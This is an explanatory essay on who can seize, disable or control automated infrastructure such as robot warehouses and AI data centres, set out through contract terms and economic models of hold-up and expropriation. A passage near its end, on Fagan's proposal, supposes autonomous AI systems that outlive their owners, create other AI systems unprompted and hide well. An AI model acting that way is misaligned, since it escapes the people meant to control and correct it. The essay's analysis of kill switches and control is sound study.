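# Who can seize or disable automated infrastructure, and what that means for control

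## What it takes to control automated infrastructure

Automated infrastructure consists of plants, vehicle fleets, networks and data centres run mainly by machines and software, with few human operators. Examples include robotic warehouses, solar parks and the computing centres that run AI models. Each installation has a legal owner, but other parties usually have some power over it too. They include the vendor that makes, updates or services the equipment, the cloud company whose servers host the software, the model provider (the firm that develops an AI model and usually runs it for customers) and the state where the installation is located. An attacker who breaks into the network may also gain such power. Some of these parties could take over the installation, while others could only stop it. Who can credibly do either matters to governments that rely on foreign equipment and to anyone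 who hopes to stop a dangerous AI system quickly.

Legal title to automated infrastructure does not guarantee control of it, because owners rely on courts and police to enforce title, usually after the event. A judge who can order a thief to return a truck may have no way to make a server abroad accept the owner's password.

### Title, possession and effective control

Title is the ownership that the law recognises. Possession means physically holding the asset, whether or not the holder owns it. Effective control is an ability, and Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, divide it into four parts. A party has effective control over a function of a system if it can

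1. see the relevant state of the system accurately enough,
2. give an instruction that the system accepts as authentic,
3. have the instruction carried out within the time required, and
4. verify the result with evidence that does not come wholly from the system itself.

A party can fail to meet any one of these requirements. A plant manager may be able to watch every machine on a screen while only the vendor has the administrator password. An operator may send a valid stop command that arrives after the damage is done. Another may rely on a display to confirm that a pump has stopped, even though the reading comes from the pump's own software and could be wrong.

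Sahoo and Shenk conclude that ownership is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A state may own AI chips and still depend on a foreign vendor's firmware or on an identity system that outsiders administer. It may also get reliable control through a provider it does not own. They call legal authority without the four abilities "nominal control". *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes much the same distinction between legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, which concerns what an operator can observe, decide and carry out.

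These are definitions, and neither work measures how often one party holds title to a machine while another controls it. Commercial contracts give a first indication. Boston Dynamics sells and leases Spot, a four-legged robot for industrial inspection. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), as revised in December 2025, the buyer receives title on delivery to everything except the software. If the buyer uses the robot as a weapon, for an illegal or ultra-hazardous purpose, or for unstructured use in a home, the software licence ends automatically and the company may disable "some or all Product functionality". The same applies if a buyer with an academic discount uses the robot for non-academic work, but the list does not include non-payment.

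A lessee possesses equipment without owning it. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023, revised December 2025), the robot remains the company's property, but the customer bears the risk of theft or damage. If the customer defaults, the company may repossess the robot "wherever found, with or without legal process".

The right to disable a machine does not by itself give effective control over it. Boston Dynamics has the right to disable a robot it has sold, but that right is of little use if the owner never connects the robot to a network, unless the robot needs periodic authorisation to keep working.

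### The layers on which production depends

An automated plant produces only while several layers work together, and different parties usually hold them.

The operator or its landlord normally holds the site, and a utility supplies the power under the state's supervision. Collins (2025), chief legal officer of Locus Robotics, which leases robots to warehouses, writes in *Legal Considerations for Robots-as-a-Service (RaaS) in Warehousing* that the customer provides smooth floors, a dedicated internet line and power feeds to the charging stations. If someone cuts the power feeds, the robots keep working until their batteries run down. Data centres can withstand less interruption. Cruzes notes that hardware is unusable without power or cooling, and that air alone cannot cool computer racks drawing more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, a density now common in AI clusters. Those racks need liquid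 cooling, so anyone who can shut it off can stop the computing. The work is hard to move elsewhere when thousands of chips are training one model in step.

The machines used to belong to the operator. Under "robots as a service", the vendor keeps title and leases them out with maintenance and software. Locus asks for a minimum commitment of three years, paid in advance. The logistics company GXO has signed such an agreement with the robot maker Apptronik. Up to 1,000 humanoid robots would enter warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If a vendor takes its machines back, the warehouse is left full of goods with too few workers to move them. The owner of the goods may have no contract with that vendor. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Top Considerations of Robotic Use in Warehouse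 Agreements* (2026) therefore advises the parties to settle who contracts for the robots and who installs and maintains them.

The vendor nearly always controls a machine's firmware, the software built into it. If the vendor stops sending updates, the machine keeps running but grows less secure and may stop working with newer systems. If the vendor sends a stop command or withholds an authorisation that the machine needs, production can stop immediately. This is called remote disabling, and it can be done through a channel built for routine updates. Some vendors openly allow for it in their terms. The supplier Rabot, for example, defines "harmful code" to include technology that disables a system or keeps a customer from using the service, and then exempts "any Rabot Disabling Device". The exemption shows that the company's lawyers wanted room for such a device, but not that the company has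 ever used one.

The software that tells the machines what to do, such as which order to handle first, runs on cloud services that the cloud company can quickly withdraw. Under its customer agreement, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), may suspend an account immediately on notice if it reasonably finds a security risk, a material breach or an unpaid bill. It may end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A government request is enough to end a contract, whereas AWS promises to give a government a customer's data only where the law or a binding order requires it. A customer whose contract AWS ends at once in this way also loses the usual promise of 30 days to retrieve its data, which makes it harder to restart on another company's servers.

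An accidental outage gave some idea of what happens to a warehouse when it loses the cloud. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's oldest and largest region lasted about three hours, with after-effects through much of the day. GeekWire reported late deliveries at Amazon's own shop and quoted an anonymous forum post by a warehouse worker, who described a full day of downtime, with staff standing ready for ten hours in case the system came back. The post is thin evidence for the length of the stoppage, but Amazon's fulfilment systems do run on AWS, so its warehouses depend on the cloud even though Amazon owns both.

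The location of the servers does not settle who controls them. *Digital Sovereignty as a Quality Attribute for Software Architectures* (2026) points out that one country's legal mandate may reach cloud infrastructure in another. The usual example is the US CLOUD Act, which covers access to data that American providers store abroad but gives no power to shut a service down. A more useful test is who can administer, access and approve. Large vendors now sell "sovereign" products to customers worried about foreign control. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI, found that they increase domestic control over computing and data but often change how customers depend on the vendor without ending that dependence.

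The AI model is the newest layer. Nomagic, which makes picking robots, runs a model in working warehouses that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company credits the model with halving how often people had to intervene because of the robots (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). If an operator loses such a model, the work either stops or returns to people, depending on how many workers the operator has kept.

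Who controls this layer depends on where the model runs. An operator can keep an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, on its own computers, where the developer cannot reach it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider sets the terms of access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend access if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service, if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts it off. The company promises reasonable efforts to give notice and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. The supplier clause means that a cloud company can stop the warehouse by cutting off the model provider, even if the warehouse has no contract with the cloud company. The risk of losing access became a practical one in June 2026, when Anthropic's models were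 withdrawn.

A robot fleet that loses its supply of spare parts or skilled staff shrinks gradually, as individual robots break down. According to Collins, Locus supplies wheels, casters and batteries, the customer supplies trained technicians to fit them, and robots that the technicians cannot repair on site go back to Locus. Only Boston Dynamics or an affiliate it has approved may repair the robots it leases out. If deliveries and repairs stop, an operator with a full storeroom may keep running for months, which is long enough to look for another supplier and far longer than a suspended cloud account allows.

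### Seizing and disabling

Seizure means taking possession of an asset against its holder's will, in order to use it or to deny it to others. When a state does this to private property the usual word is expropriation. Disabling means stopping the asset without taking possession. The two call for different abilities, as a little notation makes plain. Let *x*₁ to *x*₆ stand for the six layers (site and power, machines, firmware, cloud, model, parts and staff), each equal to 1 if it works and 0 if it does not, and let *Q* be the plant's full output. If no layer has a substitute, actual output is

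*Q* × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄ × *x*₅ × *x*₆.

A party can disable the plant by turning just one factor to 0, but to seize and run it, the party must keep all six at 1, including those that other firms hold. Soldiers at the gate secure the site and the machines but not the cloud account, so they are enough to deny the plant to its owner but not to run it.

Real plants tolerate disruption better than the formula implies, because operators keep batteries, spare machines and people who can do some of the work by hand. Each substitute reduces the power of whoever controls the layer it replaces.

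If owners can disable their machines remotely, others also gain less by seizing them. A stolen phone that its owner can lock remotely is worth little to a thief, and the same reasoning applies to a confiscated robot fleet. But a kill switch, meaning any mechanism that stops a system quickly, raises the question of who may use it. In *Kill Switches and Remote Control* (2008), Schneier asked who has the authority to limit a device, what prevents abuse of that authority, whether the owner can override the limit, and whether someone else can override the override. He thought such systems were comparatively easy to build for closed, specialised equipment but much harder to build across devices from many manufacturers. A warehouse that combines several firms' products is closer to the harder case.

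### When a threat is credible

A party that can seize or disable automated infrastructure may benefit from that ability just by threatening to use it. The threat must be credible, which means the party can carry it out and would choose to do so if defied.

The four-part test determines whether a party has the capability to carry out its threat. A vendor whose stop command no longer reaches the machines has lost that capability, even if its contract still permits it to stop them.

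A party's willingness to carry out a threat depends on what it would gain and lose by doing so after the other side has refused. Suppose a vendor earns $2 million a year from a warehouse that would lose $10 million if its robots stopped. The vendor demands a higher fee and threatens to switch the robots off. If the warehouse refuses and the vendor carries out the threat, the vendor loses $2 million a year and perhaps the trust of other customers. The warehouse's potential $10 million loss gives it reason to fear the threat, but the vendor has reason to act only if it gains something worth more than the lost fees, such as a reputation that makes other customers pay. Economists use the term "hold-up" for exploiting a partner's sunk investment in this way, and they give much weight to residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever a contract leaves open.

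A vendor that expects large future fees from a customer's sites has good reason not to switch them off. The American grocer Kroger runs some of its warehouses on robots from the British company Ocado. When Kroger decided to close three of them, it planned to pay Ocado $350 million for lost fees, about $117 million a site, according to Automated Warehouse's *Kroger to pay Ocado $350M to shut down three sites*. Other contract terms reduce what a vendor would lose by switching a site off. A vendor that has collected three years' rent in advance gives up less income, and one that has excluded liability for the customer's losses has less to fear from a lawsuit. AWS excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and caps most of what remains at twelve months' fees.

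### A warehouse with several masters

In a hypothetical warehouse, one firm owns and operates the building. A second firm owns the robots, leases them out and can command them over the network. The software that assigns the work runs in a third firm's cloud, with no copy on site. The robots also use a fourth firm's AI model, which runs on that firm's servers. The state where the building stands has police, courts and authority over the electricity supply. A foreign state has legal authority over the cloud company and the model provider.

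| Party | Can it seize the warehouse? | Can it stop the warehouse? | Can it restart the warehouse alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse owner | Already holds the site; could refuse to return the robots | Yes, by cutting the power | No |
| Robot vendor | The robots only, by repossession | Yes, by remote command | No |
| Cloud provider | No | Yes, by suspending the account | No |
| Model provider | No | Yes, by suspending access | No |
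| State where it stands | Yes, site and robots | Yes, by order, by force or through the grid | Only if it can compel or replace the other firms |
| Foreign state | No | Yes, through the cloud or model provider | No |

All six parties can stop the warehouse, but only the local state can take the whole site by force. None can be sure of restarting it alone after the others have withdrawn. Disabling its own layer is useful to a party in a negotiation because it can offer to switch the layer back on, which someone who burned the building down could not do. For example, the cloud provider can offer to restore the account in return for payment.

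The entries would change under different assumptions. If the owner runs an open-weight model on a computer in the building, the model provider can no longer stop the work. A local copy of the cloud software would likewise prevent the cloud provider from stopping it, at least until the copy needed repair. If the robot vendor has offices and staff in the country, the local state can press it to keep the machines running after a seizure. A vendor with no presence there has little to lose by refusing.

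The table shows only what each party is able to do, and on an ordinary day most of them would lose by doing it. The owner would lose its own income, and a cloud provider that cut off a paying customer without good reason would alarm thousands of others. An order from the foreign state changes the provider's calculation, because defying its own government may harm it far more than losing one warehouse's business. The local state can carry out a threat to close the warehouse without any supplier's cooperation, because police can seal the doors. To carry out a threat to seize the warehouse and run it, the state needs the robot vendor, the cloud provider and the model provider, or replacements for them. The obsolescing bargain is the claim that a foreign investor's bargaining power falls once its plant is built, partly because the plant cannot be moved. That reason is weaker here, because the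 services that make the plant work can be withdrawn.

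## Economic models of hold-up and ownership

Since the 1970s economists have modelled what happens when one firm's investment loses much of its value without another firm's cooperation. Their examples are printing presses, car bodies and a yacht, but the same reasoning applies to a plant that its vendor can switch off remotely. The models explain how a vendor can extract more than the contract allows, and why the legal owner of a machine may have little bargaining power over it.

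### How a sunk investment invites a hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain hold-up with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day, and the remaining $4,000 just covers the cost of buying and installing it. The press would earn only $1,000 a day elsewhere, after running costs. Its quasi-rent is the amount it earns in its present use beyond what it would earn in its next best use, which is 5,500 − 1,500 − 1,000 = $3,000 a day.

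Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and offer less. A second publisher would pay up to $3,500 for the press where it stands, so the first can push the price down by almost $2,000 before the owner would do better to switch. Without a second publisher, the whole $3,000 is at risk. The owner accepts a price that never repays the investment because the money is already spent and moving the press would bring in even less.

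The press owner can hold up the publisher too. Publishers cannot sell old newspapers, so the owner can threaten to remove the press unless the publisher pays more. Klein and colleagues call this threat credible "even though illegal", because the publisher would suffer heavy losses before a court could act. The owner can also avoid openly breaking the contract by inventing breakdowns or inflating maintenance bills, which are hard to disprove in court. A software vendor could similarly blame a deliberate outage on a faulty update.

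Time pressure determines how much damage such a threat can do. Newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that printing a book can be delayed and can be done by a press anywhere in the United States. They also describe a peach grower who has already spent $300,000 growing a ripe crop worth $400,000. A union that can keep other pickers out could demand $390,000 to harvest it, though normal labour costs are $45,000. The same demand would be far weaker a month earlier or later. A warehouse is in much the same position in the weeks before Christmas.

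Fear of a hold-up is costly even if nobody attempts one, because firms buy less specialised equipment, keep larger stocks and pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want. Klein and colleagues predict that firms will often merge instead. This prediction assumes that the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of common ownership as assets become more specialised. They call this assumption crucial and support it with illustrations, not a systematic test.

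### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Merging does not obviously cure opportunism. As Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out, a self-interested supplier who sells the business and becomes an employee is still self-interested. They looked for what ownership itself changes, and found it in the gaps that every contract leaves. Their argument runs as follows:

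1. Two firms sign a contract. They cannot describe in advance everything that might need deciding, so the contract is incomplete.
2. Each firm makes investments that are worth more inside the relationship than outside it.
3. Something happens that the contract does not cover. The owner of each asset holds the residual control right over it, and so decides.
4. The firms bargain over what to do. An owner who can refuse gets a larger share of the gain.
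5. Both firms foresee this at the start. A firm that expects to lose part of the return on its investment invests less.

For example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, and the book sells unexpectedly well. If the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one and can use that power to raise the price.

Grossman and Hart assume that both sides know the same facts and can renegotiate at no cost. The two sides therefore always agree on the efficient decision, and the second print run goes ahead whoever owns the press. Ownership affects how they split the gain, which in turn affects how much each invests beforehand. Applied to a remote switch, the model implies that a vendor can profit from the switch for years without using it. Counting how often vendors disable machines would miss this effect. In practice, the two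 sides may misjudge each other or take too long to agree, and then the machines stop.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as a single right, the right to exclude others from the asset. In their example, a chef can spend 100 on learning to cook for a wealthy customer aboard a particular yacht. The meals would be worth 240 to the customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the customer. A three-way split gives the chef 80, so the chef does not learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can work with any skipper and splits the 240 only with the customer, getting 120, which is worth the outlay. The skipper is easy to replace and so gets a share only by owning the yacht, but that share is enough to prevent the investment.

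Three results from Hart and Moore's general model are relevant to automated plants. No more than one party should have a veto over an asset. Assets that are useless apart, such as a lock and its key, should have the same owner. A party without whom an asset is useless should own it. The rule against multiple vetoes depends on the assumption that people invest in their own skills. Hart and Moore note that shared ownership may be better if two parties build a machine together, because a party with no stake in the finished machine has little reason to help build it.

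### Skill that nobody can seize

Some of what makes an asset productive cannot change owners. Hart and Moore (1994), in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital*, consider an investor who finances an entrepreneur's project. If the entrepreneur defaults, the investor can take the machines but cannot make the entrepreneur work. Because the entrepreneur could walk out, there is a limit to how much they can credibly promise to repay, so some profitable projects go unfunded.

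In an example from Hart and Moore's 1991 working paper, a project earns 10 in each period, and its machines are worth nothing without the entrepreneur. The entrepreneur can credibly promise to pay the investor 8 from the current period and keep 2, because the investor could seize the whole 10 if the entrepreneur did not pay. The entrepreneur cannot credibly promise 8 from the next period as well, because when that period begins, the entrepreneur can threaten to quit before earning anything and bargain the 2 up to 5.

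The same limit applies to anyone who takes a plant by force, including a state. The new holder gains only what the machines are worth without the people who understand them. Automation reduces the number of skilled people on site, but this doesn't necessarily make seizure easier, because much of the skill has moved to the vendor's engineers and the model provider's servers. Unlike human skill, software can be copied, so whoever seizes the building also gets any AI model stored in it. If the model runs on its provider's servers, the provider can withdraw it, much as an employee can quit.

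### Selling the lock and keeping the key

A vendor that sells a robot but keeps control of its software has, in Hart and Moore's terms, sold the lock and kept the key. Boston Dynamics does this under the terms for its Spot robot, described earlier. The terms' list of forbidden uses gives the company a specific contractual right to disable the robot. Control of the software also gives a vendor residual rights over matters the contract doesn't cover. The vendor may be able to decide what the next update changes, or whether the robot must contact a server before it starts work.

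A vendor that can stop a robot can exclude the buyer from using it, which is the right that Hart and Moore treat as ownership. The buyer can also exclude the vendor, by locking the door. When both parties can veto the robot's use, the buyer has less reason to invest. Suppose a warehouse owner could spend $1 million rearranging the building around its robots and get $1.8 million in return. If the owner expects the vendor to demand half of that return afterwards, the owner would keep only $900,000, which is less than the project costs, and so leaves the building as it is.

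There is a case for vendor ownership when the machines are useless without the vendor's continuing work. The customer then needs the vendor's agreement whoever owns the machines, so vendor ownership does not weaken the customer's bargaining position further, and it gives the vendor more reason to keep improving them. This favours leasing robots over buying them, at least until other firms learn to maintain them.

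Sellers kept the ability to disable equipment they had sold long before machines had software. The ice-cream franchisor Tastee-Freez made its franchisees buy all the equipment for making soft ice cream except a patented feeder mechanism, which it would only rent to them, for one dollar a month. Klein and colleagues believe the purpose was to discipline franchisees who let quality slip, because the other equipment was worth little without the feeder and a franchisee who lost it would lose most of the investment. They also recognized that the franchisor could exploit this dependence, and might even terminate all its franchisees at once after the chain had stopped growing. They knew of no franchisor that had done so systematically, and thought the resale value of the brand was part of the reason.

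### What a switch is worth

Take a hypothetical plant that earns $10 million a year before it pays its vendor $2 million. The vendor can disable the machines remotely. If it does, the owner needs six months and $3 million to change to another supplier, which charges the same fee. The owner would lose $5 million in earnings, spend $3 million on the change and save $1 million in fees:

5 + 3 − 1 = $7 million.

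The vendor can demand no more than the owner would lose by letting the machines stop and replacing the vendor. An owner who expects a second demand next year will pay less, because the first payment does not prevent it.

If the owner refuses to pay and the vendor permanently disables the plant, the vendor, by contrast, collects nothing and loses some of its reputation, plus $2 million a year for as long as the customer would have stayed. If the customer would have stayed ten more years, the vendor would lose $20 million in fees to punish the owner for not paying $7 million. The owner therefore has good reason to doubt the threat and refuse.

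How much the vendor can extract therefore depends on how much future business it has to lose. Suppose the two sides split the gain from staying together equally, as in Hart and Moore's two-party bargains, and ignore interest, reputation and the cost of serving the customer. A break would cost the owner $7 million. If the vendor expects two more years of fees, a break would cost it $4 million, and an extra payment of $1.5 million would leave each side $5.5 million better off than a break. At three and a half years of expected fees, the extra payment falls to zero. At five years, the vendor has more to lose than the owner, who could ask for a discount.

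A vendor's threat to stop the machines is more credible if the stoppage is short rather than permanent. One month without them costs the plant's owner about $667,000, net of the saved fee, and costs the vendor about $167,000. A vendor with a remote switch can stop the plant on Monday and restart it on Friday, whereas the owner of a printing press had to remove it from the building and bring it back to impose a temporary stoppage. The vendor still runs the risk that the plant's owner may use the time to start changing supplier.

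Even a permanent shutdown can be a credible threat when the usual restraints on the vendor weaken.

Suppose the owner has already told the vendor that it will leave in six months, when its new machines are ready. The owner will spend the $3 million in any case, so an immediate shutdown costs it $4 million and costs the vendor only $1 million in fees. The vendor has no later business with the owner to protect. Klein and colleagues show that if both sides know which dealing will be the last, neither can rely on trust in the one before it, and so on back to the first. A vendor that can sell its brand has a reason not to cheat even a departing customer, because doing so lowers the brand's price. A vendor that is going bankrupt may have no such brand left to protect.

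Suppose the vendor has a hundred customers like this one, all watching how it treats the others. If disabling one plant persuades fifty others to pay an extra $100,000 a year each, the vendor gains $5 million a year for a loss of $2 million. If it instead causes three others to leave, the vendor loses $8 million a year in total. Customers who cannot easily leave are likely to pay, while prospective customers are likely to buy elsewhere. The threat is therefore most credible from a vendor with many existing customers and few new sales.

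If the vendor's government can fine it $50 million for disobeying an order, obeying is cheaper, even if it means giving up $2 million a year. Paying the vendor $7 million will not help the owner, because the demand comes from the government and may have nothing to do with money.

A lawsuit does little to change these sums if it takes longer than the owner can survive without the machines. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts still had not decided the cases, and the customers who settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts promised.

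### Remedies and their limits

In the example, each month of stoppage costs the owner about $667,000 ($8 million ÷ 12), and the changeover is a separate cost. An owner can reduce its exposure by shortening the stoppage, making the changeover cheaper or removing the switch. The figures below are illustrative.

| Preparation | Time to restart | Cost of changeover | Most the vendor can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
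| None | 6 months | $3 million | $7 million |
| Software held in escrow | 2 months | $3 million | $4.3 million |
| Second supplier on standby | 1 month | $1 million | $1.7 million |
| Local operation, with no remote access | No stoppage | None | Nothing, by remote switch |

Vertical integration, in which the customer buys the supplier or the supplier buys the customer, puts the machine and the switch under one owner. The standard example is the carmaker General Motors, which bought Fisher Body, the maker of its car bodies. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher had to invest in specialised presses, so in 1919 General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) explains that this promise gave up General Motors' power to hold up Fisher. It also made General Motors dependent on Fisher, so the contract set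 the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, capped it at what other carmakers paid and sent disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then soared. General Motors came to think the price too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926.

Buying the supplier can lead its managers to put less into the business because they expect the new owner to interfere. Grossman and Hart argue that the owner cannot promise to interfere only when it is useful, because residual rights are by definition the ones that nobody could specify in a contract beforehand. Hundreds of customers also cannot each own the same robot vendor. A more limited form of integration is for the customer to buy control of the administrator password and the right to approve updates, and leave the rest of the vendor's business alone.

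Long contracts restrain both sides, but the Fisher case shows how a clause that protects one party can expose the other to hold-up. The customer can also ask for a bond. Klein and colleagues suggest that the peach grower might require one from the union, which the union would forfeit if it raised its demands at harvest time. A vendor could deposit $7 million, which would go to the plant's owner if the vendor stopped the machines without cause. Someone must judge what counts as cause, and a vendor acting on a government order will say it had no choice.

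Under software escrow, an independent agent holds a copy of the vendor's source code and releases it to the customer if the vendor fails or breaks specified promises. Klein and colleagues mention escrow agents as one answer to the problem of the last dealing, since the agent remains when the vendor has no more business to protect. Escrow gives the customer the code but not the engineers who understand it, so the inalienable-skill problem remains. The deposited copy may be out of date, and machines that accept only software with the vendor's digital signature will reject it unless the signing keys are in escrow too.

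A second supplier reduces dependence most when it can take over at once, but keeping one ready costs money. If the owner in the example pays $500,000 a year to keep one on standby, its exposure falls by about $5.3 million. Counting only that reduction, the arrangement is worth the money if the chance of a shutdown exceeds roughly 9 per cent a year. A standby supplier gives little protection if both suppliers use the same cloud company or answer to the same government. A large customer may also be able to threaten to create a rival supplier. Klein and colleagues conjecture that John D. Rockefeller won rebates from the railways by threatening to build an oil pipeline beside them. A small producer could not have made that threat, because after building the pipeline it would have depended on other producers' oil.

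An owner can remove the vendor's ability to disable the system remotely by running the software on its own computers, closing the vendor's remote access and, where the work needs an AI model, using an open-weight one. The owner must then employ people who can keep the system running and secure. The vendor can still withhold parts and updates, but that would take effect slowly.

### Whether reputation makes hold-up rare

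Many businesses depend on a supplier for years and never face an extortionate demand. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article on why firms exist began this line of research, doubted that hold-up explained much. *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2016) recounts that Coase had considered Fisher's opportunism as the reason for the General Motors takeover but dismissed it because he had concluded that contractual arrangements were generally enough to deal with such threats. Klein and colleagues themselves cite evidence that reputation also plays a role, a 1963 study in which the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay found that businesses very rarely use legal sanctions and rely largely on informal understandings.

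According to Klein and colleagues, reputation prevents a hold-up only while the present value of the extra profit from continued dealing exceeds the one-off gain from the hold-up. If the vendor in the example could extract the full $7 million once and then lose the customer, it would need more than $700,000 a year in extra profit, indefinitely, to prefer honesty at an interest rate of 10 per cent. A vendor that spends most of its $2 million fee on engineers and servers may earn less than that.

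Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, accepts that reputation usually prevents hold-ups and asks when it fails. In his account, courts and reputation together keep a relationship within a "self-enforcing range", in which both sides gain more by honoring the contract than by cheating. Hold-ups occur when market conditions change enough to push the relationship outside that range. The Fisher contract fits this pattern because, according to Klein's *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, it worked well for more than five years until General Motors' demand jumped unexpectedly.

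Klein's explanation fits both the long calm and the breakdown, though it rests heavily on a case whose meaning Coase disputed. If it is right, a vendor's clean record is good evidence of how it will behave in ordinary years but weak evidence of how it will behave in a war, a bankruptcy or a sudden market change. At those times many customers would also need a new supplier at once, so the six months in the example could easily become a year. The theory does not predict how often vendors actually disable machines, which has to be learned from case records.

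### Systems with no active owner

All these models assume that someone owns the asset and bargains over it. Software that earns money and pays its own server bills could keep running after its owner has disappeared. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan considers who should then own it. He imagines an automated newsletter that still collects articles, sends them out and takes payment after all record of its owner is lost. He also considers AI systems that create other AI systems without being instructed to.

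If the system can be traced to a creator, Fagan would apply accession, the doctrine by which a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. The creator then keeps the profits and bears the liability, and so has a reason to invest. If the system cannot be traced, ownership should depend on where it runs. A system on a private server that only one firm uses should go to that firm, since it probably originated there. For a system on a commercial cloud, Fagan prefers first possession, the rule for wild animals, under which the system belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes control. He does not favor the cloud company, because it has done nothing to attract the system and has no special reason to improve it.

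Capturing an ownerless system may cost more than the system is worth, particularly if it is malicious and good at hiding. Governments or charities could then offer bounties. Fagan rejects the simpler rule that ownerless systems belong to the government by default. Legal title would not give the government control until somebody secured the system, and because the rule would remove rival claimants, the government would have one less reason to hurry.

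The proposal is a legal argument by analogy that no decided case supports, and Fagan acknowledges that American law on computer access would have to change before anyone could lawfully break in to claim a prize. The proposal also gives the cloud company less weight than Hart and Moore's theory would. A company that cannot read or command an encrypted program may still be able to shut down the server it runs on. Whoever captures the program by first possession will have to reach an agreement with that company or move the program elsewhere.

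## Economic models of expropriation by states

Investors have a harder time enforcing a contract against a host government than customers have against a vendor, because the government controls the police and often the courts. Economists have studied this problem mainly through mines, oilfields and factories. Their models explain what stops a government from taking an investment that it could take at any time. In these models, a switch that can disable the infrastructure remotely is one more obstacle to seizure.

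Most economic models of expropriation start from the obsolescing bargain, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2009) call it the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, so a government that wants the project offers good terms. Once the company has put its money into something it cannot move, such as a mine, the government can demand higher taxes or partial or full ownership.

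Economists first applied the idea to natural resources. *Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) explains why mines and wells are easy to take. The owner spends most of the money before production begins, and the deposit cannot move. Most developing countries could learn to run a mine that already works, and the product sells at much the same price whoever extracts it. Factories fit the theory less well. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) concludes that companies lose bargaining power very slowly in industries with changing technology and growing global integration, and may even gain it over time. An automated plant has the sunk costs of a mine, but it also depends on outside software that keeps changing.

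### Why a promise not to seize is hard to believe

*Expropriation Risk and Technology* (Opp 2008) opens with a remark by Bernard Mommer, Venezuela's deputy oil minister: "The Government can promise you whatever it wants - it is not binding." International law does little to make such promises binding. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall 1990) cites a 1974 UN General Assembly resolution that recognises every state's right to expropriate foreign property. The resolution calls for appropriate compensation but leaves disputes over the amount to the expropriating state's own law and tribunals.

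The investor's home government can threaten to punish a seizure, but such threats have sometimes backfired. Under the Hickenlooper Amendment, the American president had to suspend aid to any country that took American property and did not settle within six months. Thomas and Worrall recount that the United States invoked it only once, in 1963, after Sri Lanka had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American companies. Sri Lanka then took nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, because it had already lost the aid and so had nothing more to lose.

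A government might still keep its promise to attract more investment later. As with dealings between firms, that reason disappears if both sides know when the relationship will end. The models therefore require either a relationship with no fixed end or something the investor can take away.

### Skill that the investor can withdraw

In 1984 the economists Jonathan Eaton and Mark Gersovitz modelled how the threat of seizure affects foreign investment. In their model, as Christensen summarises it, the investment depends on something intangible, such as managerial skill, that the investor can withdraw after a seizure, much as the entrepreneur can walk out in Hart and Moore's theory of debt. A larger plant is worth more to the state even without its managers, so the investor stops expanding at the point where the state's gain from taking the plant would outweigh the loss of the skill. No seizure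 occurs in this model, but the threat of one leads investors to build some plants too small and others not at all.

The result depends on the order of events. Eaton and Gersovitz assume that the state decides whether to seize before the investor commits the managers for that period. Thomas and Worrall call this assumption "rather forced". If the managers have already done the year's work, the state can take that year's output before it suffers from their departure. A remote switch comes closer to the original assumption because a vendor can stop the machines mid-production.

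The model also assumes that departing staff are hard to replace. The Suez Canal kept working after most of its foreign pilots left in 1956, while the Abadan refinery in Iran nearly stopped after its British staff left in 1951.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Thomas and Worrall, whose working paper became a journal article in 1994, rely on future investment instead. Each year a company decides how much to invest, the plant produces, and the state then chooses between the agreed payment and the entire output. If the state takes everything, the company never invests there again. The model assumes that the state cannot run the project alone, even with the equipment in place. The state keeps its word if

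*T* + *δV* ≥ *Y*,

where *T* is this year's payment, *Y* is this year's output and *V* is the value, as of next year, of everything the state expects to receive from then on. The discount factor *δ* is what a dollar next year is worth to the state today. An agreement that always satisfies this condition, and that the company also prefers to leaving, is self-enforcing, meaning that it needs no court.

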